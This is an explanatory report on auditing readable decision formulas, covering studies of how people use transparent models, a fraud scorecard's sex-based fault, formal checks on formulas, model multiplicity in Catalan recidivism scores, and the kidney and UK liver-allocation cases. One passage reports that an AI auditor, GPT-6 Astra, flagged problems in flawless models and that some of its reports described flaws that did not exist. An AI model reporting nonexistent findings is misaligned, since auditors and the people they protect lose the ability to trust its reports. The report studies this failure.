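Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. For some, the model had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it had eight. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

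In the first experiment, 1,250 people assessed twelve apartments. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of a two-input model guessed its predictions best, but they followed them no more closely than people who used an eight-input model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

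The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of how many people could live there, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. On a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one. A second experiment with 750 people used prices typical of the whole country and produced much the same results.

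Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were overloaded with information and paid less attention to the apartment because they were busy with the weights. But those who could predict the model's answer had also just written down a figure that was too high, and that figure may have influenced their own estimate.

The remaining experiments were designed to separate these explanations. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the other, 800 people saw the prediction without having to guess it first, and those who could see the weights did worse again. This suggests the guessing step was not the only cause. When the screen included a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference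 between clear and black-box models was no longer significant.

This fits the overload explanation but does not prove it, because the warning also told people to take the unusual layout into account, which might help anyone, overloaded or not. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's output, following it and estimating prices. This also suggests overload, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

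### What an auditor can do that a lay user cannot

The participants were laypeople who were paid $1 to $2.50 to price about a dozen apartments. An auditor has more time, examines the rule itself, and can test it on any case, including ones no applicant has presented.

The weights that seem to have distracted the participants helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the experiment. The researchers could easily see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment to exploit that weakness. They note that the weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

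A lender might see both effects. The department that approves the formula works much like the researchers did. A credit officer who handles one application after another is more like the participants, and might trust a score of 0.55 because the calculation is on the screen, even if the income on the form is an obvious typing error.

The researchers suggest that decision-makers record their own estimate before they see the model's, that software warn them about unusual cases, and that the weights stay hidden until someone asks for them. An auditor could adapt the first precaution by writing down how a sound rule should treat a set of test cases before reading the formula.

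### Tables and rules

The layout of a rule also affects how well people use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables with decision trees, if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs. People who used the tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and they found the tables easiest to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that the 2011 study was about credit scoring.

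The invented lender could print its nine-node rule as a table:

| Late payments | Refuse if debt is more than this share of income |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 0% |

For up to five late payments, the table gives the same decisions as the formula and requires only one division. But each added input multiplies the number of rows, so a third input with ten ranges would turn these six rows into 60.

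Lage and colleagues measured which features of a rule set make people take longer to use it. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on outside knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked a given one, or said whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from 367. They excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already read such rules fairly well.

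Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and more complicated rules made them slower but not clearly less accurate. The table shows the estimated extra time per question, in seconds:

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's result | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
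| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |

Repeating an input had no statistically significant effect in either setting. This is further evidence against node count, which rises with each repetition. The researchers were surprised that separate definitions made rules harder to work with, since breaking a complex rule into named parts might be expected to help.

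A lender might shorten its formula by supplying debt / income as a ready-made "debt ratio". The term wouldn't slow down a credit officer who uses debt ratios every day, but an applicant would have to look up the definition and might read the longer formula faster.

Questions about how a changed fact would affect the recommendation were the hardest. In the experiment on length, people took 21 seconds longer to answer them than to work out a recommendation in the medicine setting, and 14 seconds longer in the meal setting. The odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for medicines and less than a fifth as high for meals. Rejected loan applicants ask this kind of question when they want to know whether one fewer late payment would have got them the loan. Testing only whether people can work out a rule's recommendation may therefore overstate how useful the rule is to these applicants.

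### Studies with clinicians

Recent studies mostly examine professionals' preferences and how they use a tool. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, compared several ways of explaining a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) cared more about a model's overall performance and regulatory approval than about its technical details. They also thought explanations from LIME, which fits a weighted sum around one case, would take too long to interpret in practice.

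In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) limit their scorecards to a few conditions worth one point each, because they expect doctors under time pressure to make mistakes when adding up points such as +5 and −3. They report how well the scorecards predict patients' outcomes, but not whether doctors make fewer mistakes with them.

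Experience may affect how thoroughly people check. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that senior clinicians examined patients' data much more rigorously than junior ones. But the study had usable screen recordings for only nine senior and three junior clinicians, and it concerned an interactive tool rather than a formula.

Other recent experiments, with different participants, test whether people can follow a model. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out which move a decision tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people ranging from novices to experts read the curves of an additive model and answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. The finance survey described earlier likewise asked people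 to read a rule, not to find faults in it.

### An experiment with planted faults

A direct test would give auditors rules with known faults and count how many they find. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran such a test with an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, as the auditor. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three copies of each. Every copy had one planted flaw: it underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added an implausible jump at some cut-point. GPT-6 Astra could query the models but had no access to their internals, and it was not told which had flaws.

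GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script written to detect these kinds of flaw found all 24. However, GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

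These results come from three kinds of large flaws, all named in the instructions. Even so, they complicate the case for short formulas, because if an AI system can find most serious faults through queries alone, auditors may not need a short formula for that. Auditors would still have to sort the serious reports from the trivial ones, and a readable formula might help them do so.

A version with people could recruit credit officers, clinicians and staff who review models for banks. Each participant would receive several formulas, some sound and some with one planted fault, along with a calculator, the relevant policy or guideline and enough time to use them. Realistic faults are easy to find. For example, the 62-node clinical formula lowers its risk estimate for some patients as their heart rate rises, and at the lender, a customer whose account is in credit can lose a loan by earning more.

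The researchers would vary size and nesting separately, so that they could compare a long arithmetic formula with a short nested one. They would also have to include formulas without faults, because otherwise an auditor who objected to every formula would appear to perform perfectly. They would need about 93 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. Eighteen clinicians who reviewed five formulas each would provide 90 judgements, equivalent to fewer than 90 independent ones because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

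The most informative comparison would be between people who can read the rule and people who can query it but not read it. If the readers found no more faults, or took longer to find them, making the formula short enough to read would not have improved this part of the audit.

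## What can an auditor establish from the formula, and what must come from data?

Some faults are obvious to anyone who reads a short rule carefully. For example, the account-fraud scorecard that Lumadjeng and colleagues printed can flag a customer because of their sex.

### A fault in the fraud scorecard

The scorecard flags customers who collect at least 8 of 9 points. The points are based on the fitted powers in the account-fraud equation.

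| Condition | Power in the equation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| High shared count for the IP address | 0.56 | 5 |
| High shared count for the device | 0.27 | 2 |
| Sex indicator is 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low purchase value | −0.01 | 1 |

Sex has little effect on the score in the equation. The program rescales every input to run from 0.01 to 10.01, so changing the sex indicator from 0 to 1 multiplies that input by 1,001. The equation raises this input to the power of 0.01, so the score changes by only about 7%. Because the printed power is rounded, the true change could be from 3.5% to 11%. By comparison, going from the lowest IP count to the highest multiplies the score by about 48.

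Sex can decide whether the scorecard flags a customer. A customer with high counts for both the IP address and the device has 7 points and needs one more to be flagged, which either a low purchase value or a sex indicator of 1 provides. If the purchase value is not low, the card flags a customer whose indicator is 1 and clears an otherwise identical customer whose indicator is 0. If half of the customers with two high counts make low purchases, the card flags everyone in this group whose indicator is 1 but only half of those whose indicator is 0.

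The fault comes from how the researchers awarded points. If points were proportional to power, sex would earn 0.09, which rounds to zero, but they gave every condition at least one point to keep it visible on the card. The tally is worse because it flags only customers who meet all four conditions, so it can never flag anyone whose indicator is 0, no matter how many people share their device.

The directional rule, which keeps only the direction of each effect, raises the exponent on sex from 0.01 to 1. Sex can then change the score by a factor of 1,001, as much as the entire range of IP counts does. An auditor could not infer this from the accuracy results, because the directional rule's average PR-AUC over five runs was almost the same as the full equation's.

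Sex accounts for only one point in nine, so a reviewer who looked at that share might dismiss it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested a similar measure on US census data, with high income standing in for a hiring decision. Barach used the share of each score that came from protected traits to identify the decisions those traits had changed. The AUROC was 0.265, worse than guessing, because the share doesn't account for how close each person is to the threshold. Barach then rescored everyone as if they belonged to the advantaged group and ranked people by how far their scores moved, which gave an AUROC of 0.963. A high figure was likely because Barach had also used rescoring to define which decisions had changed.

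An auditor would still need documentation to know which sex the 1 stands for and how large a count must be to qualify as high. The cut-off is the median, so if more than half of the customers had the lowest possible count, the cut-off would equal that count and every customer would get the points.

Lumadjeng and colleagues say in their ethics statement that simplified rules still need a fairness assessment. A company could repair the card by removing the conditions on sex and purchase value and lowering the threshold to 7.

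### Checking every possible input

The fraud card has only 16 combinations of conditions, so an auditor can list them all. The invented lender's formula takes numbers, so the auditor can't list every case but can use algebra to cover them all at once.

The derivative of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes as that input rises. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) uses derivatives to state requirements such as "the score never falls as this input rises". For debt / income + 0.1 × late payments, the derivatives are:

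- 1 / income for debt, which is positive for anyone with an income
- 0.1 for late payments, which is always positive
- −debt / income² for income, which is negative for anyone in debt

The last of these is positive when debt is negative, so a higher income raises the score of everyone whose account is in credit, including the customer who lost a loan by earning more. The lender can fix this by entering such accounts as a debt of zero.

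Longer formulas have derivatives whose sign is hard to see. Interval arithmetic replaces each input with its full range and calculates the range of the result. Suppose debt runs from 0 to 50, income from 10 to 100 (both in thousands) and late payments from 0 to 6. The table applies the method to two ways of writing the lender's score:

| Formula | Calculated range of the score | Calculated range of the derivative for income |
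|---|---|---|
| debt / income + 0.1 × late payments | 0 to 5.6 | −0.5 to 0 |
| (debt + 0.1 × late payments × income) / income | 0 to 11 | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The first row proves that a higher income never raises the score within these ranges. The second row does not prove this, although the two formulas always give the same score. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of income as a separate quantity, so it allows income to be 100 in the numerator and 10 in the denominator. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) gives a simple example: subtracting a range from itself should give zero, but the method returns a range that extends to both sides of zero.

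The calculated range always contains the true one, so a formula that passes the test has the property. A formula that fails may still have it, so the auditor can simplify the formula or divide the inputs into narrower ranges, which brings the calculated range closer to the true one.

A constraint solver looks for a counterexample. The auditor asks it for a debt, a number of late payments and two incomes such that the lender accepts the applicant at the lower income but refuses them at the higher one. The solver finds such an applicant if debt can be negative, and proves that none exists if debt must be zero or more. For formulas that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, a program can in principle always settle such a question, though it may take very long. If formulas can also contain sines over an unlimited range, no program can settle every case.

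Developers can also impose these properties during the search. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) describes programs that calculate the derivatives of each candidate formula and check them with interval arithmetic. The formulas were sometimes less accurate, and the researchers suspect that the wide ranges produced by interval arithmetic led the programs to reject good candidates. This test is unnecessary for a scorecard in which every condition describes something adverse and no points are negative, because meeting another condition can never lower the score.

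### The reason for a single decision

A person who asks why a rule refused them is asking about one case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to answer such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "easy" means that there is a method that is fast in the sense used in the hardness proof for symbolic regression, and "hard" means that no such method exists under standard assumptions.

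| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a cut-off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these facts settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| How many possible cases with these facts get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

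Questions about trees and weighted sums are easier to answer than questions about neural networks, but neither trees nor weighted sums are easier than the other in every respect. Barceló and colleagues stress that these results are worst-case and do not measure how well people understand a model. The results also matter little for very short rules. A computer can try all 32 possible cases of a rule with five yes-or-no inputs.

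Whole-number points also make it easy to count how many combinations of conditions lead to each total. A scorecard with 77 conditions worth up to 5 points each has about 1.5 × 10^23 possible combinations, but a program can add one condition at a time and keep a running count for each total, in a table of fewer than 30,000 entries. This method treats every combination as equally common. The fraud card flags 3 of its 16 combinations, but an auditor can't calculate from this how many real customers it flags.

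More than one smallest set of facts can settle the same decision. Suppose a customer meets all four conditions on the fraud card. The two high counts and the low purchase value are enough to flag the customer, and so are the two high counts and the sex indicator. Both reasons are true and equally short, so the company could give the one about the purchase value and never mention sex.

Decision trees have the opposite problem, because the path to a decision can include facts that made no difference. Suppose the lender first asks whether an applicant has more than two late payments. It then refuses those who do if their debt is over 30% of income, and those who don't if it is over 50%. An applicant with one late payment and a debt of 60% follows a path with two conditions. But debt alone is the reason for the refusal, because the lender would have refused this applicant with any number of late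 payments.

The lender could avoid this by asking about debt first, but in other cases there may be no such remedy. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths with far more conditions than are needed to settle the outcome. One of the paper's examples, a tree built by a program that aims for short, readable trees, has a path with five conditions, two of which are enough to settle the outcome.

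A program can quickly remove unnecessary conditions from a reason. It tries dropping each condition in turn and leaves it out if every case that meets the rest still gets the same decision. None of the remaining conditions can be dropped, but the result may not be the shortest reason. Finding the shortest one is the hard question in the table. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) applies similar tests to sets of if-then rules and notes that removing conditions in a different order can produce a different set of rules. Two auditors who both simplify a rule set correctly may therefore get different versions.

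### What has to come from data

Even if the fraud card had not included sex, an auditor could not conclude that it treats men and women alike. The other inputs can act as proxies, meaning they carry information about a protected trait. For example, students in a hall of residence may share an internet address, and members of a poor household may share a device. The formula gives these customers points for sharing, but only data can show which groups they belong to.

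Barach's test changes the protected traits and any known proxies, so it misses proxies that nobody has listed. When Barach corrected the decisions the test flagged, the two groups' selection rates moved much closer together, but the lower rate was still less than 80% of the higher, the usual US benchmark. Inputs that Barach had classed as merit, such as education and weekly hours, were correlated with the protected traits.

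The formula also doesn't show which outcome the rule was trained to predict. A rule that predicts crime after release needs a record of who reoffended, and many developers use new arrests. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between groups for reasons other than crime. A return to prison is also unreliable evidence of reoffending, because some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence. With researchers from the Catalan justice department, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program that labelled about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. A scorecard trained on arrests could look the same as one trained on these labels.

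A rule's error rates depend on the people it is applied to. Singh and Castillo trained scorecards on data from people released earlier and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The table shows averages over ten scorecards. A false positive is someone who was predicted to reoffend but did not, and a false negative is someone who reoffended but was not predicted to.

| Measure | Training data | Released in 2019 |
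|---|---|---|
| False positives among people who did not reoffend | 26.1% | 43.0% |
| False negatives among people who reoffended | 22.4% | 17.0% |
| Largest gap between groups in false positives | 30.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Largest gap between groups in false negatives | 15.7 points | 5.9 points |

The points on the cards were the same in both columns. An auditor who relied on the training data would have expected far fewer false positives and far larger differences between groups than the later data show. Everyone in the training data who had not reoffended left prison between 2010 and 2014, so changes in the prison population, or in how staff recorded it, may explain part of the gap between the two datasets.

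*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines fairness as a property of a model together with a population. An auditor has to estimate it from a sample. If refusal rates are near 50%, measuring the gap between two groups to within three percentage points takes about 2,100 decisions per group. Women make up fewer than 4% of the Catalan releases, or about 70 of the people released in 2019 if the share was the same that year. With so few cases, the margin of error on a single rate is about 12 points.

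Ajarra and Basu add that a full audit can take months and the owner may want to change the model in the meantime. They propose that the owner declare in advance which kinds of model it might adopt. The auditor then identifies those that would keep the measured gap between groups unchanged. Their proposal still assumes that the population stays the same.

### Can simplifying a rule make it less fair?

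*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that simplifying a rule makes it less fair as well as less accurate, although advocates of readable rules often expect them to be fairer because people can inspect them. In the paper's model, a person's true qualification does not depend on group membership, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that lead to a high qualification. A simple rule ignores some of those features and gives people who match on the remaining ones their average score.

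Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 200 applicants, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group, have the same grades, and there are 80 places. A strong essay indicates a qualification of 90 and a weak one a qualification of 50. Strong essays came from 60 of the advantaged applicants and 20 of the disadvantaged applicants. The college draws lots among applicants it ranks equally.

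| Whom the college admits | Average qualification | Places for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by lot | 66 | 40 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then others by lot | 70 | About 47 |
| Advantaged applicants only, by lot | 74 | 0 |
| Everyone with a strong essay | 90 | 20 |

Ignoring the essays gives the result in the top row. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any simple rule, some more complex rule does better on both counts, as the rule in the second row does here. They prove this by looking for disadvantaged applicants who are better than their average score, or advantaged applicants who are worse, and ranking them separately.

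They also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. An applicant's group adds no information if a college reads the essays, but once the college ignores them, group membership helps predict who is likely to have written a strong one. A college that cares only about quality would then choose the third row. The researchers see a parallel in a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, which found that racial gaps in employer callbacks widened after some US states and cities barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records.

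The result is narrower than the title suggests. In this example, the simple rule gives the disadvantaged group twice as many places as the rule that uses all the information. The theorem shows only that some complex rule is better on both counts, and here any such rule must treat the two groups differently, which a regulator might not allow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also note that their theorems depend on one definition of simplicity, which covers short decision trees and rules that drop inputs. Other ways of simplifying may behave differently.

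A complex model used in practice only estimates people's true qualifications. On the 2019 releases in the Catalan data, scorecards had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, against 70.7% for boosted trees. The largest gap between groups in false positives was 2.5 points for the scorecards and 11.4 for the trees. On the training data, however, the scorecards had the larger gap, so the study does not show that simpler rules are fairer in general.

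Inspecting the formula helps reduce the incentive to discriminate. If a college or lender starts to use group membership openly, anyone who reads the formula will see it, as with the fraud card. A proxy for group membership would be harder to spot.

### Equally accurate formulas that disagree

An auditor usually receives only one of the many good formulas that the data support, and a second run of the same program might return a different one. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) cites an example in which four different kinds of model predict equally well but imply entirely different relationships in the data.

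Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, ran a decision-tree learner 20 times on each of 127 software-engineering problems. With the default settings, the 20 runs gave similar predictions for only 364 of 12,700 test cases. Better settings raised this to 1,740 cases, or 13.7%, but the trees remained just as varied. The learner used at most 200 labelled examples per problem, far fewer than a bank would have.

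Rayegan and colleagues also describe an earlier study that fitted a weighted sum to each of 20 samples of the same project data. About six of the weights were positive in some samples and negative in others. An auditor who checked whether each input pushed the score in a sensible direction could have approved the formula from one sample and rejected the one from another.

Formulas with the same average error can also be wrong about different people. Ikeda, Nomura and Hamano (2026), in *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression*, divide the data into clusters, group formulas by the cluster on which they do worst, and keep the best formulas of several sizes in each group. A lender using this method might find one formula that predicts well for employees and badly for the self-employed, and another that does the reverse. Most programs would return only one of the two and give no sign that the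 other existed.

Developers could at least report how stable their formula is when they repeat the search. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026), a physics paper, runs its search from ten random starting points and counts how often each structure appears in the chosen formulas. An auditor could give more weight to a term that appears in all ten runs than to one that appears once.

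### How many people the choice affects

A large number of good models does not by itself mean that many decisions are arbitrary. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that differed only in random details of training. They measured how many networks were nearly as good as the best, how often these disagreed about a case, and how often they relied on different inputs for the same answer. The three measures did not rise and fall together. Varying the initial weights often left fewer good networks but more disagreement among them.

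Singh and Castillo measured how short rules affect people's outcomes. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. They searched for scorecards that used whole-number points and had an error within one percentage point of the best they had found. They also required every card to have small gaps between groups and to lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress in rehabilitation. The search produced 78 cards.

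All 78 cards gave the same answer for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. The answer for the other 30%, roughly 560 people, depended on which card was used. Two cards picked at random agreed on about 91% of all the people released. These figures imply that the two cards agreed about 70% of the time even for these 560 or so people.

The cards agreed much more often than their error rates required. If 78 models each misclassify 35% of people, the researchers' formula guarantees only that two of them agree at least 54% of the time on average. The cards mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold, even though the points for many inputs varied widely from card to card. An auditor who read one card could therefore predict most people's outcomes under the others, but would get a misleading idea of which inputs matter.

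The 30% is probably an underestimate. The search ran out of time before it could prove that any card was optimal, so the 78 are only a sample of the cards that qualify. Adding cards could raise but never lower the number of people with conflicting answers. The extra requirements also excluded many cards. Earlier studies without such requirements, including some on American re-arrest data, often found more disagreement.

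### Auditing the whole set

An auditor who examines many near-best models together can learn things that a single formula doesn't show, such as which people's outcomes depend on an arbitrary choice of model and whether the developer could have used a fairer rule without losing accuracy. For example, searching among near-best scorecards reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups in the 2019 data to five percentage points or less. If every good scorecard gives points for the same input, the auditor also has better evidence that the input is needed.

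Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 cards produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. On the 2019 releases, false positives fell from 43.0% for a typical single card to 27.8%, while false negatives rose from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%, so raising the threshold on one card might have had a similar effect. The policy also makes the rule much longer. Each score still comes from one readable card, but checking that it is the lowest means working through all 78.

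Averaging the models is a more common solution. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) warns that averaging models that contradict one another rarely answers causal questions correctly. When such models differ widely under demanding tests, the average can do worse than the best of them. According to the paper, resolving the contradiction requires looking more closely at how the developers set up the problem.

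Agreement among all the good models does not prove fairness either. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to allocate scarce places when many selections are equally good. For example, there are more than three million ways to choose ten people from 25 who all qualify. In the paper's healthcare case study, a sample of near-best models produced only some of the possible selections. The models missed many less discriminatory selections and repeatedly left out the same people.

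One cause, according to Jain and colleagues, is that every model learns from the same records. If those records make some qualified people look risky, all the good models will rate them as risky. This could have happened to some of the Catalan prisoners about whom all 78 cards agreed. To detect it, an auditor would need better information about those prisoners or a different outcome to predict, since reading more cards trained on the same data would not help.

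## What happened when decision formulas were open to inspection?

Hospitals, transplant services and courts have relied for years on formulas that outsiders could read. Readers spotted some faults quickly, but researchers found others only by running invented patients through a formula or comparing its scores with what later happened to people. The table also includes two secret formulas for comparison.

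| Formula | Who could read it | Fault or dispute | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, 2009 | Anyone | Raises the result by 16% for Black patients | Reading |
| UK liver score, age | Specialists, with effort | Ignores any years of life beyond five | Reading, before launch |
| UK liver score, cancer | Specialists, with effort | Predicts that cancer lengthens life | Simulated patients |
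| COMPAS, a re-arrest score | Its developer | More false alarms for Black defendants | Outcomes |
| CORELS rule list for re-arrest | Anyone | Treats young men and young women differently | Reading |
| Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score | Anyone | Leaves the decision to a separate local policy | Reading |
| Care-management score | Its developer | Predicts cost instead of illness | Outcomes |

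Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, and a formula that readers checked and found sound rarely makes the news. The cases therefore can't show how often public formulas have faults, or whether secret ones have more. But a single case can disprove a general claim, such as that anyone who can read a formula will see its faults.

### A coefficient for race

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published this equation:

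GFR = 141 × min(creatinine / κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine / κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black].

Creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre. For women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.329, and for men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* describes the 2009 equation as having two slopes, because creatinine has a different effect above and below κ. For a man who is not Black and whose creatinine is above κ, the equation simplifies to 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, which has 11 nodes.

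Take a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5:

| Equation | Estimated GFR |
|---|---|
| 2009, if he is not Black | 17.9 |
| 2009, if he is Black | 20.8 |
| 2021, whatever his race | 19.2 |

In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, one man could therefore qualify while another with identical blood tests did not, because they were of different races.

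The coefficient reflected a real pattern in the data. At the same age, sex and GFR, Black adults have higher creatinine on average, according to *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Kidney Function in CKD* (2021). Differences in muscle mass do not fully explain this. *Time for some new Equations*, from NephJC, a journal club for kidney doctors, reports that adjusting for body composition reduced the difference from 12.8% to 8.7%.

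Critics objected that race is a social category, that one multiplier cannot suit everyone who reports the same race, and that a higher estimate can delay care. The race coefficient was in the published equation, so they needed no data to find it. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using it in 2017. In 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force, which considered 26 ways of estimating GFR. A year later it recommended that laboratories immediately switch to a new equation fitted without race.

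Choosing a replacement for the coefficient did require data. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues developed the new equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) and tested it on 4,050 people whose GFR doctors had measured directly. The table shows the median error, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference |
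|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the coefficient | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, coefficient left out | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.5 |

Refitting the equation without race left a difference in bias between the groups almost as large as deleting the race coefficient did. Refitting mainly divided the error between them, so estimates are now too low for Black patients and too high for others. For Black patients, the typical error is about as large as it was with the 2009 equation but in the opposite direction. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, from the US government's kidney research institute (NIDDK), acknowledges that the 2021 creatinine equation may widen the difference in bias between the groups.

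Whether the change is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. An estimate that is too low leads to earlier diagnosis and earlier access to the transplant list, but it can also lead doctors to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily or turn away a healthy kidney donor. Inker and colleagues found that the new creatinine equation raised the estimated prevalence of kidney disease among Black people and left it similar or lower among others. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the older equations had delayed. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,300 candidates had gained waiting time, an average of two years each.

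Adding a better input, the protein cystatin C, reduced the problem more than changing the coefficients did, which nobody could have worked out from the 2009 formula. Cells throughout the body produce cystatin C, and its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. An equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between the groups.

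### Five years of life

The UK's liver score is harder to read than the kidney equation. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by their Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient in the score, including age, sodium and bilirubin, and six about the donor. Earlier descriptions list 21 and seven. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who developed the score, explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that a separate statistical model produces each of the two survival figures. Both models include only the first five years of survival, because the developers lacked readily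 available data on longer survival.

That limit can reverse the order of two patients. These two are invented, and the figures are in years:

| Patient | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 35 | 32 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain 20 more years of life than the older one, but the older patient gets the liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years from donated livers among its aims, along with fewer deaths on the waiting list. The five-year limit works against the life-years aim.

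Real patients show the same pattern. Researchers modelled the score for 1,808 people assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. The median severity of liver disease was the same in both age groups, but the median predictions, in days, were very different:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

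The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm scores patients by their expected survival with a transplant minus their expected survival without one, counting only the first five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that survival with a transplant has little influence on the ranking, because most patients who receive one live for nearly all five years. The score is therefore close to 4.5 years minus expected survival without a transplant. Being younger lowers a patient's score because younger patients are expected to live longer without a transplant, and the extra decades they could live after one are not counted. The predictions may also be wrong, because waiting-list records give a biased picture of how long patients survive without a transplant.

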